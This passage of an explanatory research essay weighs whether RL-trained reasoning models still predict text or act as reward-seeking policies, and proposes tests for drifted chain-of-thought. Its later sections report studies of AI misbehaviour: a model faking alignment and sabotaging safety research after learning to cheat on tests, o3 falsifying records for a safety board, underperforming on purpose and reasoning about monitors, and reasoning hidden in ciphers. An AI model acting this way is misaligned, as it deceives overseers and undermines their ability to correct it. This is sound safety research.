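Imitation also seems to add new solutions. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts, while the RL version fell behind the base model as attempts increased. Wu and colleagues trained one base model with RL and, separately, on written solutions to the same problems. On a set of science questions, the RL version led on the first attempt by 40.8% to 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the version trained on written solutions led by 66.9% to 55.2%, and the base model scored 63.2%. Outside text can contain steps that the base model would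 almost never write, whereas RL can reinforce such steps only after the model writes them itself.

### Traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used mazes to test the assumption that a student model learns to reason by reading good reasoning. They trained small networks from scratch to find a path across a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The trace was a log of each square that A\*, a standard search algorithm, considered and each one it finished with. A program could check whether every step of a trace was legal, which nobody can do reliably for pages of English.

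For a second set of networks they shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with the log of a search through a different maze. The correct path stayed the same. They also trained one network on paths alone. Finally, they gave the networks with traces some further training with GRPO. Accuracy on new mazes of the type used in training was:

| Type of maze | Training text | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
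|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Path only | 10.0% | – |
| Without loops | Correct trace and path | 79.9% | 89.6% |
| Without loops | Trace from another maze, and path | 83.3% | 99.5% |
| Cave-like | Correct trace and path | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Cave-like | Trace from another maze, and path | 89.1% | 98.5% |

The networks needed a trace, but it didn't have to be about the maze they were solving. The irrelevant traces may have worked like the rows of dots in Pfau's experiment, by giving the networks more tokens at which to compute. Consistency seems to matter too, since in a smaller experiment, mixing a few shuffled traces into correct ones reduced accuracy, which recovered as the shuffled share approached 100%.

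A student model's success is therefore weak evidence that it uses the meaning of the traces it learned from. The maze networks were trained on one task and no natural language, which limits the comparison with R1. However, Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results from fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same mazes.

On other tasks the content clearly matters. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) describes models trained on traces reduced to numbers and symbols. Accuracy usually changed little, which suggests that these models needed the intermediate results but not the sentences around them. Replacing each intermediate number with a single special token improved accuracy at multiplying five-digit numbers, but reduced it on another task with larger numbers. An equivalent test for drifted traces would train one student model on o3's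 original traces and another on the same traces paraphrased in plain English. If both students learned the skill equally well, the strange words would not be part of what made the traces useful for training.

The maze experiment also provides an unusually clean test of conditioning. Before GRPO, the cave-maze network trained on correct traces found a valid path 56.2% of the time, and 81.1% of those paths came with a fully valid trace. After GRPO the figures were 89.1% and 43.4%. The share of all mazes with both a correct path and a valid trace therefore went from

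0.562 × 0.811 = 45.6%  to  0.891 × 0.434 = 38.7%

Conditioning on success never makes a successful output less common, so it can't do this. Yet that share fell on all five maze types the experimenters tested this network on. By contrast, traces from the network trained on mazes without loops stayed about 98% valid on such mazes.

The vocabulary had only 944 tokens, so a word like "marinade" could not appear, and the traces still looked like search logs. But after RL, fewer of them recorded a search that A\* could have made. A single illegal step makes a trace invalid, so some invalid traces may have been nearly right. Still, this is a small, checkable case in which RL on outcomes loosened the connection between what a trace appears to mean and the answer, much as the policy account describes.

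### When traces become documents

The models distilled from R1 are known to have learned to predict another model's traces, and GPT-5 may have done the same with o3's. For the distilled models, the genre refers to actual documents in their training data, whether or not it did for R1. ProRL started its RL from one of these models, which had already learned R1-style reasoning as a kind of document.

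Text by other models is common in pretraining too. In *Echo Chamber*, language models produced every format that RL could settle on. GPT-3.5 wrote the TinyGSM solutions, and two other models wrote the rest. If pretraining data included enough drifted traces, a future base model could write "vantage illusions" before any RL, and comparing its traces before and after RL would show no drift.

This makes the continuation account easier to defend for each new generation of models, but it doesn't explain how the first one came to write as it did. A predictor can learn to imitate almost any regular source of text, so its success reveals little about how the source works. In the maze experiment, networks learned by next-token prediction to write the logs of A\*, which does not itself predict text. A\* keeps a list of squares, estimates each one's distance from the goal, and explores the most promising.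 Nobody could have discovered this from how well the networks copied its logs. Similarly, the success of R1's students shows that its traces can be learned as text, which is consistent with either account of how R1 chose its tokens.

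## Is the trained model still a text predictor inside?

A network can copy the logs of A\* without working like A\*, so we have to test a trained model itself to find out how it chooses its tokens. One simple test is to give it text that people wrote and measure how well it predicts each next token. If RL only changed which kind of text the model continues, it should still predict other kinds well.

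### Predicting other people's text

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) ran this test on chat models that predate the current reasoning models. They compared versions of Llama 2 and OLMo tuned on human preferences with their base models on nine collections of text, including web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers, news and conversations with AI assistants. The tuned models consistently had higher perplexity. A text predictor tuned toward assistant replies would be expected to do worse on Wikipedia, but these models were also worse at predicting the assistant conversations, which were much closer to what they had been tuned to write.

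A model can do worse on this measure simply by becoming overconfident. If one word follows a certain phrase 60% of the time and another 40%, a model that gives exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.67 nats. If tuning pushes them to 90% and 10%, the loss rises to 0.98 nats, although the model still ranks the two words correctly. Li and colleagues tested ranking separately, with a guessing game, and the tuned models were worse at that too. Training both kinds of model further on text from each collection generally didn't close the gap.

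Li and colleagues think that acting and predicting conflict. A model can write a long, coherent answer more easily if it can roughly anticipate its later text, but to predict other people's writing well, its uncertainty has to match how unpredictable that writing is. When the tuned models generated text, they gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. When a tuned model answered the same prompt a hundred times, about a quarter of the answers typically shared an identical stretch roughly a sentence long. The tuned Llama model's internal state also contained more information about its next few tokens than the base model's did.

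These results fit the policy account better than the continuation account, but they come from a different kind of training, in which the reward reflected human preferences. The models had also learned from example conversations by ordinary next-token training, which could have caused part of the loss.

Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for models trained by outcome-based RL. The closest is *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), which found that perplexity on mathematics problems rose in Llama and OLMo models during 150 steps of RL that rewarded *incorrect* answers. Rewarding wrong answers might well do more damage than rewarding correct ones. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) used ordinary rewards but measured only the likelihood of solutions to test problems. As training went on, the solutions that the base model had written became less likely, including the correct ones,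 which conditioning on success would have made more likely.

Benchmarks suggest less damage. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL on mathematics left scores on six general benchmarks essentially unchanged, while supervised training lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average. Shenfeld and colleagues found a similar contrast. One of their benchmarks, HellaSwag, involves choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, which is close to text prediction. But scores on this kind of benchmark depend only on which option the model ranks first, so the overconfident model in the example above would keep its score while its loss went up.

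A model that predicts everyone else's text perfectly might still choose its own tokens by something other than prediction, just as someone who can finish other people's sentences might take notes in a private shorthand. Examining what the network does while it reasons gives more direct evidence.

### Steering a base model into reasoning

If RL mostly reuses what the base model can already do, nudging the base model at the right moments should make it reason. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built a system that does this for nine pairs of base and reasoning models.

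They began with the reasoning models' activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it processes text. They averaged these over each sentence of a trace and trained a small second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe each average using only a few categories. They used 5 to 15 categories per model, for steps such as checking a result or going back to try something else.

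For each category, they then trained a steering vector, a list of numbers to add to the *base* model's activations. The training adjusted the vector to make the base model more likely to write the token the reasoning model would have written.

To solve a new problem, the two models run side by side. Where they agree on the next token, the program writes it. Where they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and the program adds the matching vector to the base model before it writes. These are the results on a standard set of mathematics problems for three reasoning models that started from the same 32-billion-parameter base model:

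| Reasoning model | How it learned to reason | Base model alone | Base model with steering | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| R1-Distill | Imitating R1's traces | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |
| QwQ | Imitation, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% |

Across three problem sets and four model sizes, steering closed about 76% of the gap for models trained by RL, with only 5 to 12% of tokens steered. It closed only about 10% of the gap for models trained to imitate R1, and about 20% for QwQ. Replacing the trained vectors with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did without steering, so the benefit didn't come from merely disturbing the model.

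Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model *when* to use steps that the base model can already perform. This supports the continuation account of the steps themselves, since the base model, when steered, produces them from what it learned by predicting text. However, the reasoning model still determines at every token whether to steer the base model and in which direction, so the experiment doesn't show that the base model can choose the steps on its own. Under the policy account, RL would teach this kind of choice, such as checking a result when checking tends to help. The experiment fits a mixed picture, in which a learned policy selects among steps that text prediction supplies.

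Steering reproduces the RL-trained model better than it reproduces R1-Distill, which learned to reason by imitation, using next-token prediction alone. So if researchers found unfamiliar mechanisms inside a reasoning model, they couldn't conclude that training on reward had produced them. Venhoff and colleagues add that their method of training the vectors may simply work less well for models like R1-Distill.

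### Learning from thirteen numbers

Another way to find out how much RL has to add is to limit how much it can change. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, froze every weight in a model and let training control only a few new numbers. Each weight matrix *W* becomes

*W*′ = *W* + *U* Σ ( *v*<sub>1</sub>*P*<sub>1</sub> + … + *v*<sub>*u*</sub>*P*<sub>*u*</sub> ) *V*<sup>⊤</sup>

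where *U*, Σ and *V* describe the strongest directions in the original matrix and the *P*s are fixed random matrices. Training can adjust only the *v*s, and many matrices share the same ones. They work rather like the knobs on a mixing desk, which change the balance of a recording but can't add an instrument.

RL on just 13 trainable parameters raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on school arithmetic from 76% to 91%, while supervised training of the same number of parameters on written solutions reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information the model has to store under each method. A written solution contains many details that don't affect whether the answer is right, and next-token training pushes the model to learn them all. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information per sample, all of it about whether the model succeeded.

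In a second set of experiments, the same untrained model is listed at 88.2% on arithmetic, so part of the 15-point gain may come from details of the test, such as how the model presents its answer. Small updates also helped on harder problems. Over six sets of mathematics problems, the model's average score was 40.3% before training, 53.2% after RL that trained 196 numbers, and 55.2% after RL that trained all 7.6 billion weights.

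The 13 numbers occupy 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 takes about 17 bits, so an update of this size could specify only about a dozen tokens. Most of the skill must already have been in the model. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was there and only the style had to change, for instance towards longer answers. They started from instruction-trained models, so these results can't show how far a base model was from the same skill. With a Qwen model specialized in mathematics, an update of 196 numbers produced only 29% of the gain from full training.

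### How many weights does RL change?

Developers usually let RL change every weight, but most seem to stay the same. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged after RL or related preference training, including 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. After supervised training, only 6% to 15% were unchanged.

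Much of this apparent sparsity came from rounding. Models usually store their weights in a 16-bit format with few digits of precision. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), this format loses any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size, although training software also keeps a more precise copy in which such changes can add up. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues used a more careful comparison in *The Path Not Taken* (2025) and found that RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged. The lowest figures came from the two ProRL models, which were trained for an unusually long time. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also reports that the unchanged share shrinks as RL continues. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, making each change larger, most of the apparent sparsity vanished.

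They still think it reflects a real effect, because in five RL runs that began from the same model but used different data and algorithms, the changes fell on the same weights more often than chance would predict. The changes also tended to avoid the strongest directions in each weight matrix, which supervised training changes heavily. This evidence suggests that the pretrained network strongly influences where RL makes its changes, as one would expect if RL adjusts existing mechanisms instead of building new ones.

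However, a small change to the weights can cause a large change in behaviour. DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 671 billion weights, so the 14% that changed is still about 94 billion. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes were spread over nearly every layer and weren't confined to a few directions within each layer.

Changing one number can also be enough to make a word much more common. Since a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, adding 9 to the score for "marinade" at every step, with the rest of the network unchanged, would multiply its odds by e<sup>9</sup>, or about 8,100. o3 used the word more often than web text does by a similar factor. The altered predictor that got stuck repeating a marker would also need only a tiny edit, yet it could hardly finish a page.

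Nearly every weight in a layer can also change without affecting what the network computes. This happens if someone renumbers the layer's neurons and moves their connections along with them. So it isn't surprising that Shenfeld and colleagues couldn't predict how much a model forgets from the size or sparsity of its weight changes. They could predict it from the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on the new task.

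### When the base model lacks the skill

All the RL-trained models in the steering experiment came from the Qwen family, as did the best results with tiny updates. Morris and colleagues note that Llama models needed around ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, and that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Evidence that RL reuses old skills may therefore come mostly from models that already had those skills.

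Sullivan and Koller propose that drift occurs when RL has to find new behaviour. They trained three small base models on school arithmetic, either with RL or on written solutions, with five runs of each. These models tend to continue with further problems after answering the first, so they counted how often either the first or the last answer from the base model was right. For Qwen the figure was already 61%, so RL mostly had to teach the model to stop, and it raised the figure to 79%. With RL, Llama's figure rose from 8% to 23% and Gemma's from 3% to 12%.

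Other models were worse at predicting the answer from part of a trace when the trace came from an RL version of Llama or Gemma than when it came from a version trained on written solutions, even when the two versions were similarly accurate. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Separate RL runs of Llama or Gemma were also worse at predicting answers from one another's partial traces than separate supervised runs were, which suggests that each RL run had drifted in its own direction.

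This would explain how RL can reuse a text predictor's skills in one model and loosen its language in another. It would also fit the policy account where drift is strongest, because the text predictor couldn't supply the new behaviour. But the evidence is thin, since it comes from three small models with mild drift, tested on one set of problems. The models trained on written solutions had also learned a public style that the readers may have known well, which would make their traces easier to follow.

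### Does narrow training change the whole character?

The continuation account has an attractive explanation for why training a model on one narrow task sometimes changes its behavior on unrelated tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on several thousand examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. The resulting model sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should rule over people, in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment. It didn't appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

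This is what we would expect if the model infers who is writing. Let *c* be a possible character for the assistant, *x* a request in the training data and *y* the reply. Then

P(*c* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*c*) × P(*y* | *x*, *c*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model initially assigns a 99% probability to the assistant being well-meaning and 1% to it being malicious. A malicious assistant slips in a security hole 30% of the time, and a well-meaning one does so by mistake 0.1% of the time. After one example with a security hole, the probability that the assistant is malicious rises from 1% to about 75%. If the user asked for insecure code, both characters would supply it, so the probability stays at 1%.

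The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues treats later training in roughly this way, though it doesn't require the network to do the calculation exactly. GPT-4o evidently didn't, because with these numbers three examples would make malice almost certain, yet after training on thousands of real examples it misbehaved only some of the time.

Betley and colleagues used next-token training, so their result alone isn't evidence about RL. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, also from 2025, provides more relevant evidence. Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with RL in coding environments from Anthropic's own training where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including pretending to be aligned and trying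 to sabotage safety research.

Telling the model during RL that cheating was acceptable prevented most of this other misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. This technique is called inoculation prompting. Anthropic compares it to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play. According to the persona selection model, cheating with permission is poor evidence of a bad character.

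Another explanation involves no inference about a writer. A network uses the same weights for many tasks, so if pretraining gave it features that respond to harmfulness in general, training that strengthens them for code will also strengthen them for advice. An inoculation prompt would then work by tying the behaviour to the prompt, so a model that learned to cheat when told it may cheat would have learned less about what to do without that permission. A policy could show both the spread from code to advice and the effect of the prompt.

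Emergent misalignment is good evidence that RL doesn't replace what a model learned from text. A model rewarded for passing tests can learn to cheat on them and then also engage in sabotage. The reward doesn't connect these behaviors, so the model probably learned the connection from human writing, where it is common.

### Misaligned actions without a malign persona

The case of o3 looks different. OpenAI's post on metagaming (reasoning about how someone outside the scenario might grade or monitor the model) describes a stretch of capabilities RL during which o3's rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed high in many of the test scenarios. In one scenario, the model answers a survey privately and must then give a copy of its answers to a safety board, which will deny it upgrades if it seems to want power. o3 often falsified the copy, about as frequently at the end of this training as at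 the beginning. By the end, it also falsified records 95.2% of the time in a scenario about a measurement log.

If a bad character were responsible, it should show up elsewhere. Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for a misaligned persona in the model, such as the "bad boy persona" that other OpenAI researchers described in models with emergent misalignment, and found none. They also gave o3 Betley's questions and some tests from Anthropic's study, and saw no misaligned behaviour or reasoning. One trace from the survey scenario reads, "we must decide what to answer to board to maximize final reward".

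On the policy account, the model acts on its guesses about what earns reward, which it can do without playing a villain. Defenders of the continuation account can answer that o3's training gave it little evidence for a villainous character. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare throughout this stretch of training, so o3 had hardly any cheating to generalize from, unlike the model in Anthropic's experiment. The character could also be something other than a villain, such as a nervous exam candidate, who might lie to the examiners in order to pass and still give decent answers about how to treat people. Some of the falsification in the log scenario may also be obedience, because the developer's instructions push the model hard towards a goal.

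The exam candidate persona is plausible, but it was chosen after the fact. Some character will fit almost any pattern of behaviour, so the persona explanation needs to predict something about o3 that researchers don't already know. For example, it could predict that o3 shares other habits of exam candidates in situations where those habits bring no reward.

What happened after the later safety training is harder to explain by a single character:

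| Scenario | Misaligned actions before | In the released o3 | Metagaming before | In the released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 95.2% | 0.7% | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 1.7% | 10.8% | 23.5% | 54.5% |

The model almost stopped falsifying the log, but in the other scenario it underperformed on purpose more often. A more honest character should have behaved better in both, so this looks more like separate lessons for separate situations. Still, one character can be honest about records and worry about what happens to it after a high score. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't know whether the model stopped reasoning about oversight in the log scenario or only stopped writing that reasoning down.

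Schoen and Nitishinskaya also steered o3, much as Venhoff and colleagues steered base models. They built vectors from pairs of texts that differed in whether the model was in an evaluation or in real use, and added or subtracted them while o3 worked. If o3 acted according to which situation it judged itself to be in, steering it towards "evaluation" and towards "real use" should have had opposite effects. But in some tests, steering in either direction removed the misaligned actions. They conclude that, for this model at least, the difference between evaluation and real use isn't the right concept.

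## Which observations could tell the two accounts apart?

In the argument over whether drift is the default, nostalgebraist asked Schoen which observations his view ruled out, and Schoen asked 1a3orn what he would expect to see if his own view were wrong. nostalgebraist allowed a third position, that the evidence is too messy to support either side, but anyone who takes that position has to stop citing the evidence. Defenders of each account of drifted traces should likewise say which observations would count against it.

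Stated loosely, the policy account rules out almost nothing. Sullivan and Koller prove that outcome-based RL permits unlimited drift. They imagine a model that always writes the trace people would be least likely to write, then gives the best answer. As we blend more of this model into the starting one, the reward never falls below its starting level, while drift grows without limit. Successful training is therefore compatible with any wording, so the claim that "the model picks tokens for reward" doesn't predict "marinade" any more than it predicts textbook algebra.

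Under a second theorem, any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach. But Sullivan and Koller's definition of drift covers the answer as well as the trace, so the theorem doesn't clearly predict that models with readable traces will be weaker than they could have been. People sometimes get Sarah's total wrong, so 18 has some probability in ordinary language, and a model that writes perfect textbook working but never answers 18 has infinite drift. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, though they still count this as drift, and they haven't yet tested the theorem in an experiment.

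The continuation account is equally untestable when stated loosely, because any system that writes text predicts its own output perfectly. The testable version is that the odd words behave like words in a document, and that what the base model learned from text explains their behaviour. The testable version of the policy account is that only the words' effect on later steps and on reward explains their behaviour. These stronger versions lead to different predictions in at least five cases.

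| Test | Continuation account predicts | Policy account predicts | Origin of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Show a base model several drifted traces | It soon predicts the next one nearly as well as the RL model does | It learns how common the odd words are, but not where they belong | Proposed here, extending a suggestion from the SPAR project |
| 2. Repeat RL with a new random seed | The same odd words return | Each run has its own | Published versions exist |
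| 3. Swap the odd words for arbitrary tokens and retrain briefly | Synonyms work better than arbitrary tokens | Any token works if its use is consistent | Proposed here |
| 4. Change who seems to be writing | Competence changes with the writer | Competence stays the same | Proposed here |
| 5. Translate the trace into plain English | The translation still supports the answer | Some of the support disappears | Schoen |

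All five tests need an open-weight model with drifted traces, and most also need its base model. No ideal candidate exists. GPT-OSS lacks o3's vocabulary, and the small models in the SPAR project seem to have learned to ignore their own gibberish. Experimenters may have to train a more suitable model first, then run the tests at several points in its training, because a word that has no effect early in training may become useful later.

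### Test 1: showing a base model the genre

The procedure is to put *k* drifted traces in a base model's prompt and measure its loss on another trace by the same RL model. The RL model's own loss is the lowest any predictor can average on its traces, so the quantity to watch is the gap between the two. For traces of *T* tokens it is

*G*(*k*) = (1/*T*) E<sub>*y*∼*π*</sub> [ ln *π*(*y*) − ln *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *k* traces) ]

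If a drifted trace belongs to a genre in the ordinary sense, *G* should fall quickly as *k* grows, just as a reader gets used to a dialect after a few pages.

An average over all tokens would hide most of what matters, so the experimenter should measure the gap between the models separately at the odd words. Suppose a base model initially gives "marinade" a probability of one in ten million where the RL model gives it one in a hundred, a gap of 11.5 nats. If five example traces raise the base model's probability to one in 500, the gap shrinks to 1.6 nats. To check that the base model has learned where the word belongs and not just that it is common, the experimenter can move the odd words to random positions in the example traces. If the gap shrinks just as much, the base model learned nothing from the words' original positions.

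Yue and colleagues measured a base model's perplexity on RL traces without any examples in the prompt, which corresponds to *k* = 0. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more detailed comparison, in which the RL model generates a trace by always taking its most probable token, and the experimenters mark every position where the base model's most probable token, given the same preceding text, is different. Repeating this with a drifted model could show whether the marks fall on the odd words or on the mathematical decisions around them.

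The main confound is skill. A base model may predict a trace badly because it lacks the mathematical ability to work out the next step, so the experiment also needs plainly worded traces of the same quality for comparison. The base model should date from before 2025, because a later model's pretraining data may include o3's transcripts.

Another reason a failure would be hard to interpret is that examples in a prompt can fail to teach a way of writing that next-token training can teach. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) reports an attempt to make open-weight models reason in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that "dog" becomes "qbt". Prompting never got the models to reason coherently in it, but one of them learned to after fine-tuning. A success wouldn't settle much either, because base models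 can learn regular text from sources that don't predict text, such as the logs of A\*. A gap that stayed wide at the odd words after both prompting and fine-tuning, but closed on plain traces, would count heavily against the continuation account.

### Test 2: running RL twice

Conditioning a base model on success has only one result, so two runs with the same base model, problems and reward should arrive at the same odd words at about the same rates. If reward alone determines the wording, nothing favours "marinade" over "gazebo", and each run should develop its own set of odd words.

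The published results conflict. In Sullivan and Koller's experiment, separate RL runs of Llama and Gemma followed one another's partial traces less well than separate supervised runs did. For Qwen, which could already solve most of the problems, the RL runs followed one another's traces better than the supervised runs did. Separate RL runs may therefore diverge less when RL brings out behaviour the model already has than when it has to find new behaviour.

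In the SPAR project, on the other hand, "Schedulers", "Illuminate" and a few other strange tokens appeared in run after run. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Sullivan and Koller measured whether one run could follow another, not which words the runs used. Their models also wrote ordinary English with odd phrasing, while the SPAR models, sampled at high temperatures, wrote junk.

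Counting the words that two runs share would be a more direct test, but the count is better compared with the overlap between samples drawn from the starting model before RL, at the same temperature. RL can only reinforce tokens that the model samples, and both runs sample from the same starting model, so they would tend to pick up the same junk tokens even if the policy account were right. A baseline that assumes random choice would therefore overstate the evidence for the continuation account. If two runs each picked 50 favourite tokens at random from a vocabulary of 150,000, they would share 50 × 50 / 150,000 ≈ 0.017 tokens on average, so even two shared words would look remarkable.

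Different vocabularies don't prove that there is a policy either. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared ordinary text predictors that differed only in their random seed. The models' predictions became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again, except in the smaller models, which never reconverged. The models agreed more on common and grammatical words than on rare words and content words, such as "marinade". Those seeds affected pretraining, whereas two RL runs share a base model, but the result shows that predictions of rare words can also vary by chance between models trained only to predict text.

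The words' frequencies would be more informative than the list of words. On problems that the starting model solves 60% of the time, conditioning can raise a word's frequency by two thirds at most. If "Schedulers" reappeared in every run at a thousand times its original rate, the starting model would have influenced which word became common, but something other than conditioning would have made it common.

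### Test 3: swapping the words

The word "watchers" might help o3 because of what it means, or because o3 always uses it in the same way. An experimenter can distinguish these explanations by replacing the word throughout a set of traces, briefly retraining the model on the edited traces, and comparing it with a copy given the same amount of retraining on the originals.

| Replacement for "watchers" | If its ordinary meaning helps | If only consistent use helps | If it does nothing |
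|---|---|---|---|
| "Observers" | Little or no loss | Loss, then quick recovery | No change |
| One arbitrary token throughout | Loss, then slow recovery | Loss, then quick recovery | No change |
| A new random token each time | Lasting loss | Lasting loss | No change |

The first two rows should differ clearly under the continuation account and not at all under the policy account. Because of the last column, someone should first ban the word while the model is writing, to test whether the word has any effect.

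Swapping tokens can also scramble the spacing between words, and the model might do badly for that reason. Tokenizers usually have two tokens for a word, one with a space in front of it and one without. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025), which studies how models learn substitution ciphers from examples, therefore exchanges tokens only within each of these groups and leaves special tokens alone.

The ROT-13 experiment comes close to the arbitrary-token row, except that it enciphered every word. After fine-tuning on enciphered reasoning, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from R1 could reason in ROT-13 and answer in English. Some test questions required it to identify a person and a state along the way. In its enciphered reasoning, it identified the person correctly 73.5% of the time and the state 83.7%.

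The test's main confound is that each enciphered word still stands for an English word, so a model can recover from the swap by learning that the new token means "watchers" and carrying on as before. Recovery alone would fit both accounts, so the comparison depends on how fast the model recovers. Examining the model's activations would also help. The same experiment used the logit lens, which converts the activations in a middle layer into the token they most favour, and measured how often that token was the English word behind the cipher. This method could show whether "marinade" in a drifted trace consistently decodes to some plainer word, such as "requirement", in the middle layers.

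### Test 4: changing the writer

A text predictor has to estimate how skilled the writer is. If a page opens with clumsy algebra, it should predict more clumsy algebra. But a policy trained to get answers right isn't rewarded for doing worse when the page looks like a schoolchild's homework.

The experimenter takes the opening of a drifted trace and, without changing the mathematics, adds signs of a different author, such as a heading that attributes the notes to a struggling student or spelling habits typical of such a student. The RL model then finishes the trace, and the experimenter records how often it is right. The base model takes the same test as a control. If the cues don't affect the base model's accuracy, finding no effect on the RL model doesn't help tell the two accounts apart.

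The cues can only distinguish the two accounts on problems that the RL model still gets wrong fairly often. If the base model solves a problem 60% of the time after an expert's opening and 20% of the time after a student's, conditioning on success would raise both figures to 100%, and a conditioned predictor would look just like a policy.

*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) has the nearest published design, but it tests whether models notice such tampering, not whether it makes them less competent. In one condition, another model paraphrases the first half of a trace, and the target model has to continue from the paraphrase. In another, the target model receives a trace that a different model wrote, sometimes without its second half or with an irrelevant step inserted. Varying the other writer's apparent ability and scoring the answers would turn this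 into a test of the two accounts. Li and Goyal's interruption experiment, in which RL made small models better at returning to the original question, suggests that the policy account would do well in such a test, though their interruptions changed the topic, not the author.

A cue that suggests a weak writer could easily lower accuracy just by interfering with the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* mentions an exploratory experiment in which asking a model to break its thoughts into blocks, without changing any of the words, lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems by 7%. The cue therefore has to be compared with an equally intrusive one that suggests a strong writer. Models may also read "notes by a struggling student" as an instruction to play the part, which was already a problem in the experiment on Qwen3's persona. Spelling habits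 are less likely than headings to be read that way.

### Test 5: translating the trace

Schoen, who compares drifted traces to private notes, would like someone to train a model to clean up such traces and undo the drift. If the continuation account is right, the odd words have fairly stable meanings. A model that learns to translate them on one set of problems should then succeed on another, and its plain versions should lead to the same answers as the originals.

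A translator might solve the problem itself and write up its own solution. Sullivan and Koller's procedure suggests a remedy. They withheld the question from the models that read the traces and scored agreement with the *writer's* answer, whether or not it was correct. If Sarah spends $18 in a trace, a faithful translation should lead its reader to answer 18.

Another useful check is whether the model relied on its original trace. Sullivan and Koller tested this by replacing each trace with one of about the same length from a different problem, then measuring the probability the model still assigned to its original answer. That probability fell significantly for every model they report, by an average of 0.69 in one of Llama's RL runs. Their slightly drifted models were therefore using the content of the traces, unlike the maze networks that Valmeekam and colleagues trained on irrelevant traces.

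Anthropic has run the most relevant large experiment, on readable traces. It had an older Claude model paraphrase 10,000 correct mathematical traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then trained the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the paraphrases and, separately, on the originals. The two versions did almost equally well on a standard set of mathematics problems. Training on empty traces, or on traces that only counted from 1 to 3,000, gave poor results, so good results required the reasoning but not its exact phrasing.

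Smaller base models did much worse overall, but again the choice of training traces made little difference. The exception was a second set of paraphrases, made in chunks and less consistent in style, which lowered the scores, especially for small models. The otherwise similar scores are good evidence against a hidden code in that model's phrasing, but they provide little evidence about drift, because the original traces were in normal English.

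The SPAR experimenters proposed a version of this test for gibberish, which they credit to Fabien Roger. It would compare a base model trained on traces with the gibberish deleted to the same base model trained on the unedited traces. This avoids giving a finished model a trace full of gaps. However, Anthropic found that randomly dropping 5% of the words from training traces lowered scores slightly and dropping 20% lowered them a lot, whether the traces were originals or paraphrases. Damaged text is evidently hard for base models to learn from, so the test should include a third set of traces with the same number of ordinary words deleted.

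*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) argues that paraphrasing and retraining is a poor test whatever the result. If the student model does as well on paraphrases, either the trace had no code or the code survived the paraphrase. If it does worse, the paraphrase removed either a useful code or some ordinary content that the answer depended on. The objection also applies to translation, but experimenters can still estimate an upper limit on the code's contribution. A comment in the discussion of Anthropic's experiment suggests that if a paraphrase breaks at least a fifth of any code, the code's whole contribution is probably no more than five times the observed loss. With scores of 80% on the originals and 79% on the paraphrases, the limit would be five percentage points. The estimate assumes that the loss is proportional to the share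 of the code broken, which would not hold for a code with built-in redundancy.

A translation would be informative if it captured everything a competent reader can find in the trace but failed to support the answer, while the original supported it. The trace's odd words would then contribute to the answer in a way that their meaning doesn't explain. A successful translation wouldn't refute the policy account, because private notes can have meanings too. Whether people can read the original also matters little. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues in which models, when prompted to, compressed text into a form that people can't read but other models can still use.

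### Why closed models are out of reach

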